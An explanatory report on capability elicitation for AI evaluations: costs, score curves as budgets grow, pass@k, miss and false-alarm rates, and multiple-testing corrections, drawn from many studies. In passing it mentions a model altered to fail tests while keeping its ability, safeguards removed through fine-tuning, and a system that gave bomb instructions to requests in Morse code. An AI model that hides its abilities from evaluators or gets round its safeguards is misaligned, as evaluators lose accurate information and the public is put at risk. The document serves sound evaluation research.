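# Dividing elicitation effort across thousands of AI capabilities, and how reliable the results are

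## What is capability elicitation, and what does its budget pay for?

*Capability elicitation* is the search for a setup that gets an AI model to show what it can do, using prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A *capability* is something the model can do under some feasible setup, whether or not it does it when first asked. The model's first answer to a plain question is often a poor guide to its capabilities. For example, a model that fails a programming task when it has to write the whole solution in one go may pass once it can run the code, read the error message and try again, even though the model itself hasn't changed. The *elicitation budget* is the computation, money and staff time available for elicitation, in total or for one capability.

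The gap between a model's first answer and the best obtainable one matters most to evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, because someone trying to misuse a model will not give up after one failure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach, which aims for the score a model could reach with as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. One reason is that anyone who steals a model, or downloads an openly released one, can remove its safeguards with a little further training. Another is that someone may discover a new technique after release. The paper cites a 2024 project in which tools and step-by-step reasoning, among other methods, raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) by up to 20 times. Working hard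 to draw out a model's abilities also gives the evaluator some protection against a developer who has altered the model to fail the test while keeping the ability.

Testing before release sometimes misses harmful behavior. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release.

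Nobody has settled how much effort an evaluator should put into elicitation. There is always another way to improve a score, as Shah and colleagues point out, so elicitation has no natural stopping point. They consider exceeding the likely attacker's effort, but judge that probably too conservative. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scales the effort to the resources of the attackers in each scenario. The reviewers scored this at 75% and asked what those resources were. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says attackers vary in technical skill, knowledge of the field and access to computation, so a state hacking unit could plausibly draw abilities out of a model that an amateur would not.

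### From a better prompt to further training

Rewriting the prompt takes the least work. An evaluator asks the model to plan before it acts or to break the task into parts, or puts a few solved examples before the question. Adding tools takes more work, because somebody has to connect the command line, the Python interpreter or the browser and check that it works. A *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and lets it act in steps. The more elaborate setups on AISI's list have several copies of a model criticise one another's answers.

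The budget also pays for tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, because developers charge by the token. A *run* is one attempt by a model at one task under a fixed setup, and an evaluator can buy longer runs or more of them. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did both in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per run on their five main benchmarks, in one case several hundred times the usual limit, and had the model summarise its earlier work whenever the record grew too long. They also gave each model five runs at every task in each test condition. An evaluator can spend the same number of tokens on one long run or ten short ones. The better choice depends on the task, because a short run is wasted if it ends before the model has made any progress.

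Training a model for one capability usually requires the most resources up front. The evaluator fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of examples, here from the field being tested. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques for improving finished models and divided the computation each one needs into a one-time amount for training and an extra amount each time someone uses the model.

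| Technique | One-time cost (share of original training) | Cost of each use (multiple of the plain model) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | none | 10× |
| Solved examples in the prompt | none | 5–50× |
| Training to use a web browser | about 0.01% | 1× |
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | about 0.1% | 1× |
| Agent scaffold (a system called LATS) | none | about 80× |
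| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | about 0.05% | 200× |
| Further training on cleaned science and mathematics text | about 10% | 1× |

The ranking by cost is therefore only rough. A prompt that takes five minutes to write can make every later run ten times as expensive, while a fine-tuned model often costs the same to run as the original. The figures are also from 2023 and exclude human labour.

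The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) repeats the main finding, that such enhancements generally need less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. Even that can be expensive for an evaluator, whose budget is much smaller than a developer's. Davidson and colleagues quote an estimate of $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4. Fine-tuning with just 0.01% of that computation would cost $5,000, so an evaluator who fine-tuned separately for each of a hundred capabilities would spend $500,000 before testing anything.

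### What the budget pays for

Tokens are the easiest item to price, and published costs vary widely. *CFAgentBench* (2026) tests AI agents on construction-company finance with 40 tasks. Running each task five times cost between $0.78 and $2.98 on models with openly available weights, and would cost about $57 on Claude Opus 4.8. *EarthVerse* (2026), which covers Earth systems and natural hazards, cost $43 to run on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and $3,272 on Claude Fable 5. *FutureSim* (2026) replays world events to agents over a long simulation, and a single run cost about $50 on one model and $150 on another. The cheapest benchmark in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) averaged $13 per evaluation. The team did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, another of its benchmarks, because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

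Much of the spread in cost comes from token prices. On *EarthVerse*, DeepSeek V4 Flash used more than twice as many tokens per task as Claude Fable 5 but cost about a seventieth as much. *EarthVerse*'s cost totals may be too high, though, because it appears to price every token for a model at the same rate. For Claude Haiku 4.5 that rate is $5 per million tokens, whereas the mix of input and output tokens in *CFAgentBench* averages about $1.20 per million for the same model.

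The cost of a run also grows faster than its length, because a typical scaffold sends the whole history back to the model at every step. If each step adds *s* tokens, then over *n* steps the model reads about *sn*²/2 tokens, so doubling the number of steps quadruples the input. Input made up about 97% of the tokens in *CFAgentBench* for this reason. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of scientific judgment whose development took $11,364 in model fees, found that token use often grew faster than the limit on messages. Summarizing earlier steps reduces the extra cost, as do developers' discounts on repeated text.

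The budget also pays for building the tasks and checking that they are solvable and correctly scored. An AI auditor can do a first pass of the checking. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) puts the cost at $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. Expert time has no comparable published price. Before anyone can test whether a model "can help an amateur build a bioweapon", experts must decide which weapons count and how much help is meaningful. Shah and colleagues say this takes an enormous amount of threat modelling, which means working out who could do what harm and how. Some evaluations also need people to grade free-form answers, or volunteers to attempt a difficult task with the model's help.

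Calendar time before release is the hardest item in the budget to buy with money. Renting more processors shortens a queue of runs but doesn't speed up a trial with human volunteers. Evaluators can't test constantly, so developers leave a buffer, measured in training computation or months, to avoid a model crossing a dangerous threshold between rounds of tests.

An evaluator pays some of these costs once for the whole list of capabilities and others again for each entry. Write *F* for the shared costs, *bᵢ* for the tasks, checks and special training that capability *i* needs, *rᵢ* for its number of runs and *cᵢ* for the price of one run. The total is then

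*B* = *F* + Σ (*bᵢ* + *rᵢcᵢ*).

*F* includes the general scaffold, the grading software and the processor that hosts the search system in *FutureSim*. Threat modelling is partly shared, since one analysis of cyberattacks can serve dozens of related skills. The longer the list of capabilities, the smaller each one's share of *F*, which favours general tools over specialised ones. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold across their main benchmarks and got comparable results that way, but they warn that a scaffold built for a particular benchmark can shift the measured score substantially. A fault in a shared scaffold also affects every capability measured with it.

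One automated system produced a list of 433 capabilities and 11,800 tasks for mathematics alone. Running each task five times would take 59,000 runs, which would cost about $17,000 at the *CFAgentBench* rate for Claude Opus 4.8. The total would be about $477,000 at the *EarthVerse* rate for Claude Fable 5, roughly $8 a run, and nearly $3 million at $50 a run. Mathematics questions are probably near the cheap end, but each of these totals covers only one model in one setup, with no search for a better setup. Much smaller bills already strain academic groups. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, costs thousands of dollars to run on some models.

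### Two ways of being wrong

Suppose a task presents a twenty-line program with a security flaw in one line and asks the model to name the line. Model A can find such flaws, but under the evaluator's setup it gets there in only one run out of five. Its *solve rate*, the probability that a single run succeeds at a task under a fixed setup, is 0.2. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. If the runs are independent and the solve rate is *p*,

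pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ,

which gives model A a pass@5 of 0.67. The remaining third of the time all five runs fail, and an evaluator who then reports that the model cannot do the task has made a *miss*: the model has the capability and the evaluation reports it as absent.

Model B cannot find flaws. It picks a line at random and is right one time in twenty, so its solve rate is 0.05 and its pass@5 is 0.23. An evaluator who accepts a single success as proof will credit model B with the skill in almost a quarter of five-attempt evaluations. Reporting a capability that the model lacks is a *false alarm*.

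To guard against lucky successes, McFadyen and colleagues count a model as able to do a task only if it succeeds in at least two of five runs. In the example, replacing the single-success rule with theirs would cut false alarms on model B from 23% to 2% but raise misses on model A from 33% to 74%. Requiring three successes in 25 runs would lower both error rates compared with the single-success rule, to about 13% for false alarms and 10% for misses, but would take five times as many runs.

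The two errors also do different damage. A miss may lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs, while a false alarm may lead it to restrict a harmless one. Shah and colleagues note that protective measures often hold back useful applications and slow development. Missing a model's ability to help with pathogens could be catastrophic, while missing its ability in a branch of algebra may not matter to anyone. An evaluator with a fixed budget and several hundred capabilities to cover has to decide, without yet knowing which of them the model has, where the next five runs or the next week of an expert's time would prevent the worst mistakes.

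## How much does a measured capability depend on the effort spent on it?

A *score curve* gives the score a model reaches as a function of the effort an evaluator puts in, measured for example in runs or tokens. A published score is one point on that curve, at the level of effort the evaluator chose. If the curve is flat around that point, a different amount of effort would have given much the same score. The score is only a lower bound on what the model can do if the curve is still climbing there.

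McFadyen and colleagues built their curves from long runs. For each run, they recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first submitted a correct answer. The height of the curve at *t* tokens is the share of runs that had succeeded by then. Suppose a model attempts one task five times, succeeds after 200,000 tokens in one run and after 3 million in another, and fails in the other three. Its score is 0% at a budget of 100,000 tokens, 20% at 1 million and 40% at 10 million. An evaluator who stopped each run at 100,000 tokens would have reported that the model cannot do the task.

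### Gains from larger budgets

The study covered 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, though no model took every test. In the main experiment, three Claude Opus models and three GPT-5 models attempted five benchmarks, with ten runs per task for each model. In five of those runs the model was told whether each submission was correct, and in the other five only that its answer had been saved. For hacking, McFadyen and colleagues reused earlier AISI data. Ten models had attempted 71 capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model attacks a system to find a hidden string, with up to 50 million tokens per run. Five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. In both hacking tests, the models were always told whether they had succeeded.

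In the main experiment, a model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. A second model ended the run once three submissions in a row meant the same thing.

The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from the largest that published evaluations typically allow to the one used in this study. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
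|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

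The paper doesn't define its ± values, which presumably show how much the gain varied between models. If so, some models gained a lot on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam and others gained very little. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 12 tasks, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to 1.4 tasks.

The small gain on TerminalBench understates the effect of a larger budget, because the typical budget was already so large that the study raised it by only about a third. For an increase of that size, the score rose faster than on Humanity's Last Exam. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from a smaller budget and finds that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench is the exception, since a budget more than 600 times as large added only a third of a point.

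### When a curve has levelled off

To decide whether a curve has reached a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget. If *y*(*B*) is the score at the largest budget *B*, the remaining growth is

*g* = [*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat a curve as level when *g* is below 1, which means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

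By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag exercises at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. On The Last Ones, two of the five models levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it could get no further and Claude Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed most of the attack.

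The threshold is very sensitive at these sample sizes. On SWE-Bench Pro, each model had 500 runs with feedback and 500 without, so two late successes push *g* above 1. On FrontierMath, each model had only 60 runs of each kind, and a single late success puts *g* above 5. This may be why SWE-Bench Pro shows no clear pattern, with Opus 4.5 still rising only without feedback and Opus 4.6 only with it.

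A curve can also level off because runs end early. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs on every main benchmark except TerminalBench ended before the model had used up its tokens, because it had started repeating its answer. A setup that pushed the model towards new ideas might have kept the curve rising.

Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues split this progress into three parts:

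- *Reach* is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs.
- *Efficiency* is the number of output tokens it needs for the tasks within its reach.
- *Reliability* is the share of runs in which it solves those tasks.

Reach improved on all six benchmarks analysed. Between the oldest and newest models, the estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by 63 points on FrontierMath and 49 points on the capture-the-flag exercises, but by less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on only four of the six, most on the capture-the-flag exercises, where the newest model needed about a quarter of the output tokens.

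A budget adequate for last year's models can therefore miss much of what this year's models can do. The averages also hide declines on some tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a new model has every ability the old one showed.

### Long tasks run out of budget first

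AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) describes experiments with Irregular, a security company. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its private collection of hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators in the field normally allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

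Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate AISI measured. If a doubling adds 5 points, then 20 more points require 16 times as many tokens. Individual runs were still affordable. AISI's averaged about $10 and all cost less than $60, while Irregular paid under $1 for easy tasks and nearly $100 for a few hard ones. Most of the expense comes from repeating such runs over many tasks, and AISI is working on forecasting high-budget scores from cheaper runs.

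AISI warns that its samples were too small to give precise success rates and that it could not fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. The study also covered only hacking. Later results on mathematics and expert questions suggest that the effect of effort extends beyond hacking, but HealthBench shows that it is not universal.

Task length explains part of the difference. AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any model had used to succeed, for 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. Doubling the human time multiplied the token requirement by about 1.6 to 2, with a lot of variation around the trend. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, for example, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

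Effort can have a large effect on summary figures. A model's *80% time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, this horizon rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend in time horizons over the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

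### Which point on the curve to report

Limits on money and time cut curves short in the same way. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) gave agents real open-source programs and asked them to find a security flaw, write an input that triggers it and repair the code. The table shows the percentage of 615 tasks that each model completed under different spending limits. Every run also had a 90-minute limit.

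| Model | $1 | $2 | $5 | $10 | No cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 19.2 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 10.6 | not run |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4.4 | 8.1 | 14.5 | 20.7 | not run |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.7 | 11.9 | 17.4 | 22.6 | not run |

Opus 4.5 came last with a $1 limit but had the highest score in the table without a cost limit. It costs more per token than the others, and more than half of its runs hit the $10 limit. The time limit was probably lowering its score too, because the last 30 minutes added 10.9 points and the 30 minutes before that added only 9.3, although Shi and colleagues describe the returns to extra time and money as diminishing. Removing the cost limit raised the score of its successor, Opus 4.6, from 37.9% to 62.6% on an enlarged set of 920 tasks.

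METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compares several ways of reducing such a curve to one number. Most evaluations report the *score at fixed expenditure*. At $5 per task, Gemini 3 Pro scores highest, with 17.4%. A score at one spending limit is a fair summary if all the curves flatten early, but here the ranking depends on the limit chosen. A fixed limit can still help distinguish models that would all succeed with a larger one.

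The *score at the practical plateau* is closer to what an evaluator of dangerous capabilities wants to know. In the table, only Sonnet 4.5 seems to reach a plateau, at a little over 10%. A model that is still improving at the largest budget has no such score.

An evaluator can also choose a score and measure the cost of reaching it. This *expenditure at fixed score* suits questions about attackers, who need a certain level of performance and have limited money. Gemini 3 Pro reaches 10% for less than $2 per task, while Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 need between $2 and $5. If a model never reaches the chosen score, the evaluator learns only that the cost exceeds the largest budget tried.

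METR also points out that a curve taken from a single long run may differ from one built from separate runs at each budget. Someone who expects to work for a week will start differently from someone who has a day, and an agent might too. The early part of a curve from a long run could therefore be wrong for a model that knows it has only a small budget. METR says nobody knows how large this effect is.

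### One long run or several short ones

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether the same number of tokens reveals more capability in a single run or in ten runs a tenth as long. They counted the ten runs as solving a task if any of them succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
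| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

The percentages are for the full budget. On TerminalBench, one long run works better than several short ones when the budget is below about 5 million tokens. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

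The measured gain on HealthBench is probably too high. The AI model that graded the answers overrated 17% of a checked sample by more than 0.2, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, and underrated 18% by as much. When one success in ten is enough, a single overrated answer can turn a failure into a success, so these errors don't cancel out, even if they do on average, as McFadyen and colleagues argue.

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens per session to work on 14 problems with no known best solution, such as making a program as fast as possible. It rated the best solution so far with Elo scores, the system used for chess players. A lead of *D* Elo points means odds of 10^(*D*/400) to 1 of winning a comparison.

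Independent attempts give a baseline for judging the agents' progress. If one person makes *n* attempts and another makes *m*, and all the attempts are equally good on average, each attempt is equally likely to be the best. The odds that the first person made the best attempt are therefore *n* to *m*. This corresponds to a lead of 400 log₁₀(*n*/*m*) points, so making ten times as many attempts always adds 400 points.

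Several agents beat this rate early in a session, but when Liu and colleagues pooled the problems, all four had fallen below it by the largest budgets. Once an agent falls below this rate, starting a new session helps more than continuing the old one. On one packing puzzle, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 Elo points and ten short sessions by 355. An evaluator who always uses one long run, or always ten short ones, will therefore get closer to the limit of some abilities than of others.

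### Scaffolds and training

Engineering work can change a score as much as extra tokens. Shi and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two scaffolds with the same limits of $10 and 90 minutes. It completed 10.6% of the tasks in Claude Code and 5.4% in OpenHands. OpenHands used up tokens by loading entire files, while Claude Code searched for the relevant lines. In Claude Code, $2 was enough for Sonnet 4.5 to reach 5.5%, about the same score as in OpenHands with the $10 limit.

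The scaffold's effect depended on the task. When the agents received a working attack and only had to repair the flaw, Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4% in Claude Code and 68.9% in OpenHands. The weaker scaffold halved the score for the whole job but lowered the score for repair alone by only about a ninth, so no single correction factor would have fixed both results.

Even small details of a scaffold affect measured capability. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, had five inexpensive models write three programs for each of 100 problems and then pick one to submit. This produced 376 correct submissions out of 500, fewer than the models managed with a single attempt, mainly because the selection step often returned no choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437. Choosing the program that passed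 the most of the problem's published examples raised it to 453, at lower cost and without writing new programs. In the same study, installing a missing software library raised Claude Opus 5.5's score on the programming problems from 93% to 99%.

A 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues looked at improvements from prompting, tools, scaffolds and further training, and estimated how much more computation the original training would have needed to raise the score by the same amount. Many of the estimates fell between 5 and 20 times. These estimates are for much weaker models than today's, and newer results vary too much between tasks to apply a single multiplier to a long list of capabilities.

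None of the experiments in this section retrained a model. Even a completely flat score curve leaves open what fine-tuning would add.

### Feedback that a real user would not get

In half of the main runs and all of the hacking runs, the models McFadyen and colleagues tested found out whether their submissions were correct. Someone using a model on an unsolved problem has no answer key, so the measured gains might be larger than that person could get.

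The runs without feedback remove part of this worry. On FrontierMath, the larger budget added 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without it, and on the two software benchmarks feedback made almost no difference to the gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, removing feedback reduced the gain from 15.5 points to 8.3.

Scoring was lenient even in the runs without feedback, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. A user who receives a dozen different answers doesn't know which one to believe. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

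Yang and colleagues measured this loss directly. In programming, at least one of the three candidates was correct in 457 cases, and the published examples were enough to find a correct one in 453 of them. The mathematics problems had no such check, and the model Qwen3-Next produced a correct answer to 38 of 60 but submitted a correct answer to only 30, one fewer than when it answered once.

How much this objection matters therefore depends on the capability. An attacker can see whether an exploit works, so it is realistic for a test to give the model that information. It is also realistic to explain why the model's last run failed. Doing so raised Opus 4.5 from 34.1% to 41.2% in Shi and colleagues' tests, although they compared two attempts with one. A person following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen might need weeks in a laboratory to find out whether the instructions were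 right. For tasks like that, an evaluator should score the answer the model settles on, because a user couldn't build a setup that has an answer key.

### Why equal budgets are not equal tests

If an evaluator allows a million tokens per run for every capability, HealthBench gets about 60 times the budget at which all six of McFadyen and colleagues' models had stopped improving. TerminalBench gets a budget near the bottom of its usual range, and much of the improvement comes at larger budgets. Giving every capability the same amount of money instead would not fix this mismatch, because some tasks would still need far more tokens than others and a shared scaffold would still suit some better than others.

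No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a budget of one million, every model AISI tested would have failed, including those that can carry out the whole attack when given more tokens.

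## How often will a small budget miss a capability the model has?

At a solve rate of *p*, a run fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* independent runs all fail with probability

P(miss) = (1 − *p*)ᵏ,

which is the same as 1 − pass@k. At a solve rate of 0.2, it falls from 33% with five runs to 4.4% with 14.

An evaluator who has just watched *k* runs fail doesn't know *p* and wants to know how large it could still be. A common convention rules out any solve rate that would produce that many failures in a row less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ᵏ = 0.05 for *p* gives the upper bound

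*p*ₘₐₓ = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*).

After five failures the bound is 45%, so the model might still solve the task nearly half the time. The bound falls to 19% after 14 failures and to 8% after 38. For larger *k* it is close to 3/*k*. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same mathematics to harmful answers. To have less than a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, an evaluator needs to see no harmful answers across 299 prompts.

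Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift someone's beliefs, by dividing the probability of the result if the model is dangerous by its probability if the model is safe. Five failures have a probability of 0.33 if the model has a capability with a solve rate of 0.2, and a probability of 1 if it could never succeed, so they cut the odds that the capability is present to a third of what they were. Someone who thought it very likely beforehand should still think it fairly likely.

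A test that better distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones can provide far more evidence than repeating a weaker test. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failure of that procedure is as much evidence that a model is safe as about 4,400 harmless answers on a benchmark where the dangerous model would answer harmfully 0.1% of the time and the safe one 0.05%.

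### An invented list of 2,000 capabilities

Suppose an evaluator has a list of 2,000 capabilities, with one task for each, and counts a single success as proof of a capability. The model has 200 of these capabilities, each with a solve rate of 0.2. If the evaluator runs every task five times, for 10,000 runs in total, they will miss about 66 of the 200.

The table shows how this changes with the solve rate.

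| Solve rate | Misses after 5 runs each (of 200) | Runs to find one capability with 95% probability | Runs each to find all 200 with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 66 | 14 | 38 |
| 0.05 | 155 | 59 | 162 |
| 0.01 | 190 | 299 | 823 |

Finding all 200 takes less than three times as many runs per capability as finding one. Every extra run multiplies the expected number of misses by 1 − *p*, which is 0.8 in the example. With *m* capabilities present, the expected number of misses is *m*(1 − *p*)ᵏ. To bring it down to some small number δ, the evaluator needs

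*k* = ln(*m*/δ) / −ln(1 − *p*)

runs per capability. The number of capabilities appears only inside a logarithm, so ten times as many of them add about 10 runs each at a solve rate of 0.2, whatever the starting point. This also helps an evaluator who has no idea how many capabilities are present. Planning for all 2,000 takes 48 runs each instead of 38.

The total cost still grows quickly, because every capability on the list needs the extra runs, including the 1,800 that the model lacks. At $8 a run, roughly what *EarthVerse* cost on Claude Fable 5, five runs for each of the 2,000 capabilities would cost $80,000. Thirty-eight runs each, or 76,000 in total, would cost about $600,000. Giving some capabilities more runs than others could reduce the cost.

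The 45% bound after five failures holds for only one capability at a time. For the bounds on all 2,000 capabilities to hold at once with 95% confidence, each must allow for a much less likely run of bad luck, so five failures rule out only solve rates above 88%.

### Lucky successes accumulate too

Suppose that a model passes the test for a capability it lacks in 1% of runs, perhaps through a lucky guess or a grading mistake. Testing each capability five times then produces about 88 false alarms among the 1,800 absent capabilities, and testing each one 38 times produces about 571. The longer test finds practically all of the 200 real capabilities, but it also reports nearly three times as many false ones.

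Extra runs therefore need a confirmation step, and the cheapest one is to require more than one success. Requiring two successes in five runs, as McFadyen and colleagues did, would reduce the false alarms from 88 to about 2 but would miss 147 of the 200 capabilities. With 38 runs the evaluator has much more room:

| Successes required in 38 runs | False alarms (of 1,800) | Misses (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
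| 1 | 571 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 6 | 0 | 40 |

Repeated success is weak confirmation if the same error can produce every success. For example, a grading program that accepts a particular wrong answer will accept it every time the model gives it. Somebody should therefore read the transcripts of the successful runs or try the model on a different task for the same capability. Requiring three successes leaves about 210 capabilities to check this way instead of 771.

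The right requirement depends on which mistakes the evaluator wants to limit. Statisticians have standard methods for two aims. The methods for both aims start from a *p-value* for each capability, which here is the probability that a model without the capability would, by luck, succeed at least as often as the tested model did.

One aim is to keep the chance of *any* false alarm below, say, 5%. Holm's procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. In the example, a capability needs six successes to pass.

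The other aim is to limit the expected *share* of false alarms among the reported capabilities. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds the last p-value in the sorted list that is no larger than 0.05 × *i*/*m*, where *i* is its place in the list, and accepts everything up to that point. Four successes are then enough to report a capability. The evaluator typically finds 32 more real capabilities, with about one false alarm.

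Limiting the share of findings that are false suits a screening round whose findings will be tested further, since a few false ones only waste some of the follow-up work. Limiting the chance of even one false finding makes more sense when each finding has serious consequences by itself, such as stopping a release.

The same choice applies to misses, where dangerous capabilities call for the stricter aim. Fourteen runs limit misses to about 4% of the capabilities the model has, or 9 of the 200. An evaluator who must not miss any needs the 38 runs.

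*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) illustrates the effect of such corrections on a published table that ranked nine models by their scores on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, so could not compare the models question by question, which would probably have been more sensitive.

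### Some tasks are much harder than the average

The invented example gives every capability the same solve rate. Real solve rates vary enormously, and using their average in the miss formula gives a miss rate that is much too low for a small budget.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The runs cover three models and two scaffolds, with ten runs of every configuration. The table compares the measured success after five runs with two predictions based on the single-run score.

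| Model | Solved in one run | Solved at least once in five | Prediction if all tasks were equally hard | Prediction from Wang's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 88% | 59% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99% | 86% |

If all tasks were equally hard, five runs would leave DeepSWE-preview with 12% of the tasks unsolved. They actually left 47%.

The last column uses a finding from Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Across many models and benchmarks, the solve rates of individual questions roughly follow a U-shaped curve, the Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) distribution, where *p* is the model's average score. Most questions lie near one of the ends, so the model solves them almost always or almost never. Averaging the miss formula over this curve gives

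P(miss) = (1 − *p*)(1 − *p*/2)(1 − *p*/3) … (1 − *p*/*k*).

The chance that the next run succeeds falls from *p* to *p*/2 after one failure and to *p*/3 after two, because each failure makes it more likely that the task is hard. The curve still overestimates success here. Wang notes that there are some questions that no model answers correctly, which would explain at least part of the overestimate.

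If the 200 capabilities in the example had an average solve rate of 0.2 but followed this curve, five runs would miss about 123 of them instead of 66. Thirty-eight runs would still miss about 83, and each further doubling of the runs would find only about 13% of those remaining. This is a harsh assumption, since more than a third of the capabilities would have solve rates below 1%, and an evaluator might reasonably say that the setup barely elicits those. Five failures are not enough to tell whether a capability is one of them.

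### Standard errors that are too small

Unequal tasks also affect the error bars on a score. The *standard error* measures how much an average would typically vary if someone repeated the evaluation, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions and splits the variance of the score into two parts. With *n* questions and *K* answers to each,

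variance of the average score = (*V*_q + *V*_a/*K*) / *n*.

*V*_q is the variance between questions, which differ in difficulty, and *V*_a is the average variance between answers to the same question. Adding questions reduces both parts, while adding answers per question reduces only *V*_a/*K*. If solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *V*_q is 1/12 and *V*_a is 1/6. Four answers per question then give half the variance of one, and even an unlimited number would reduce it by only two thirds.

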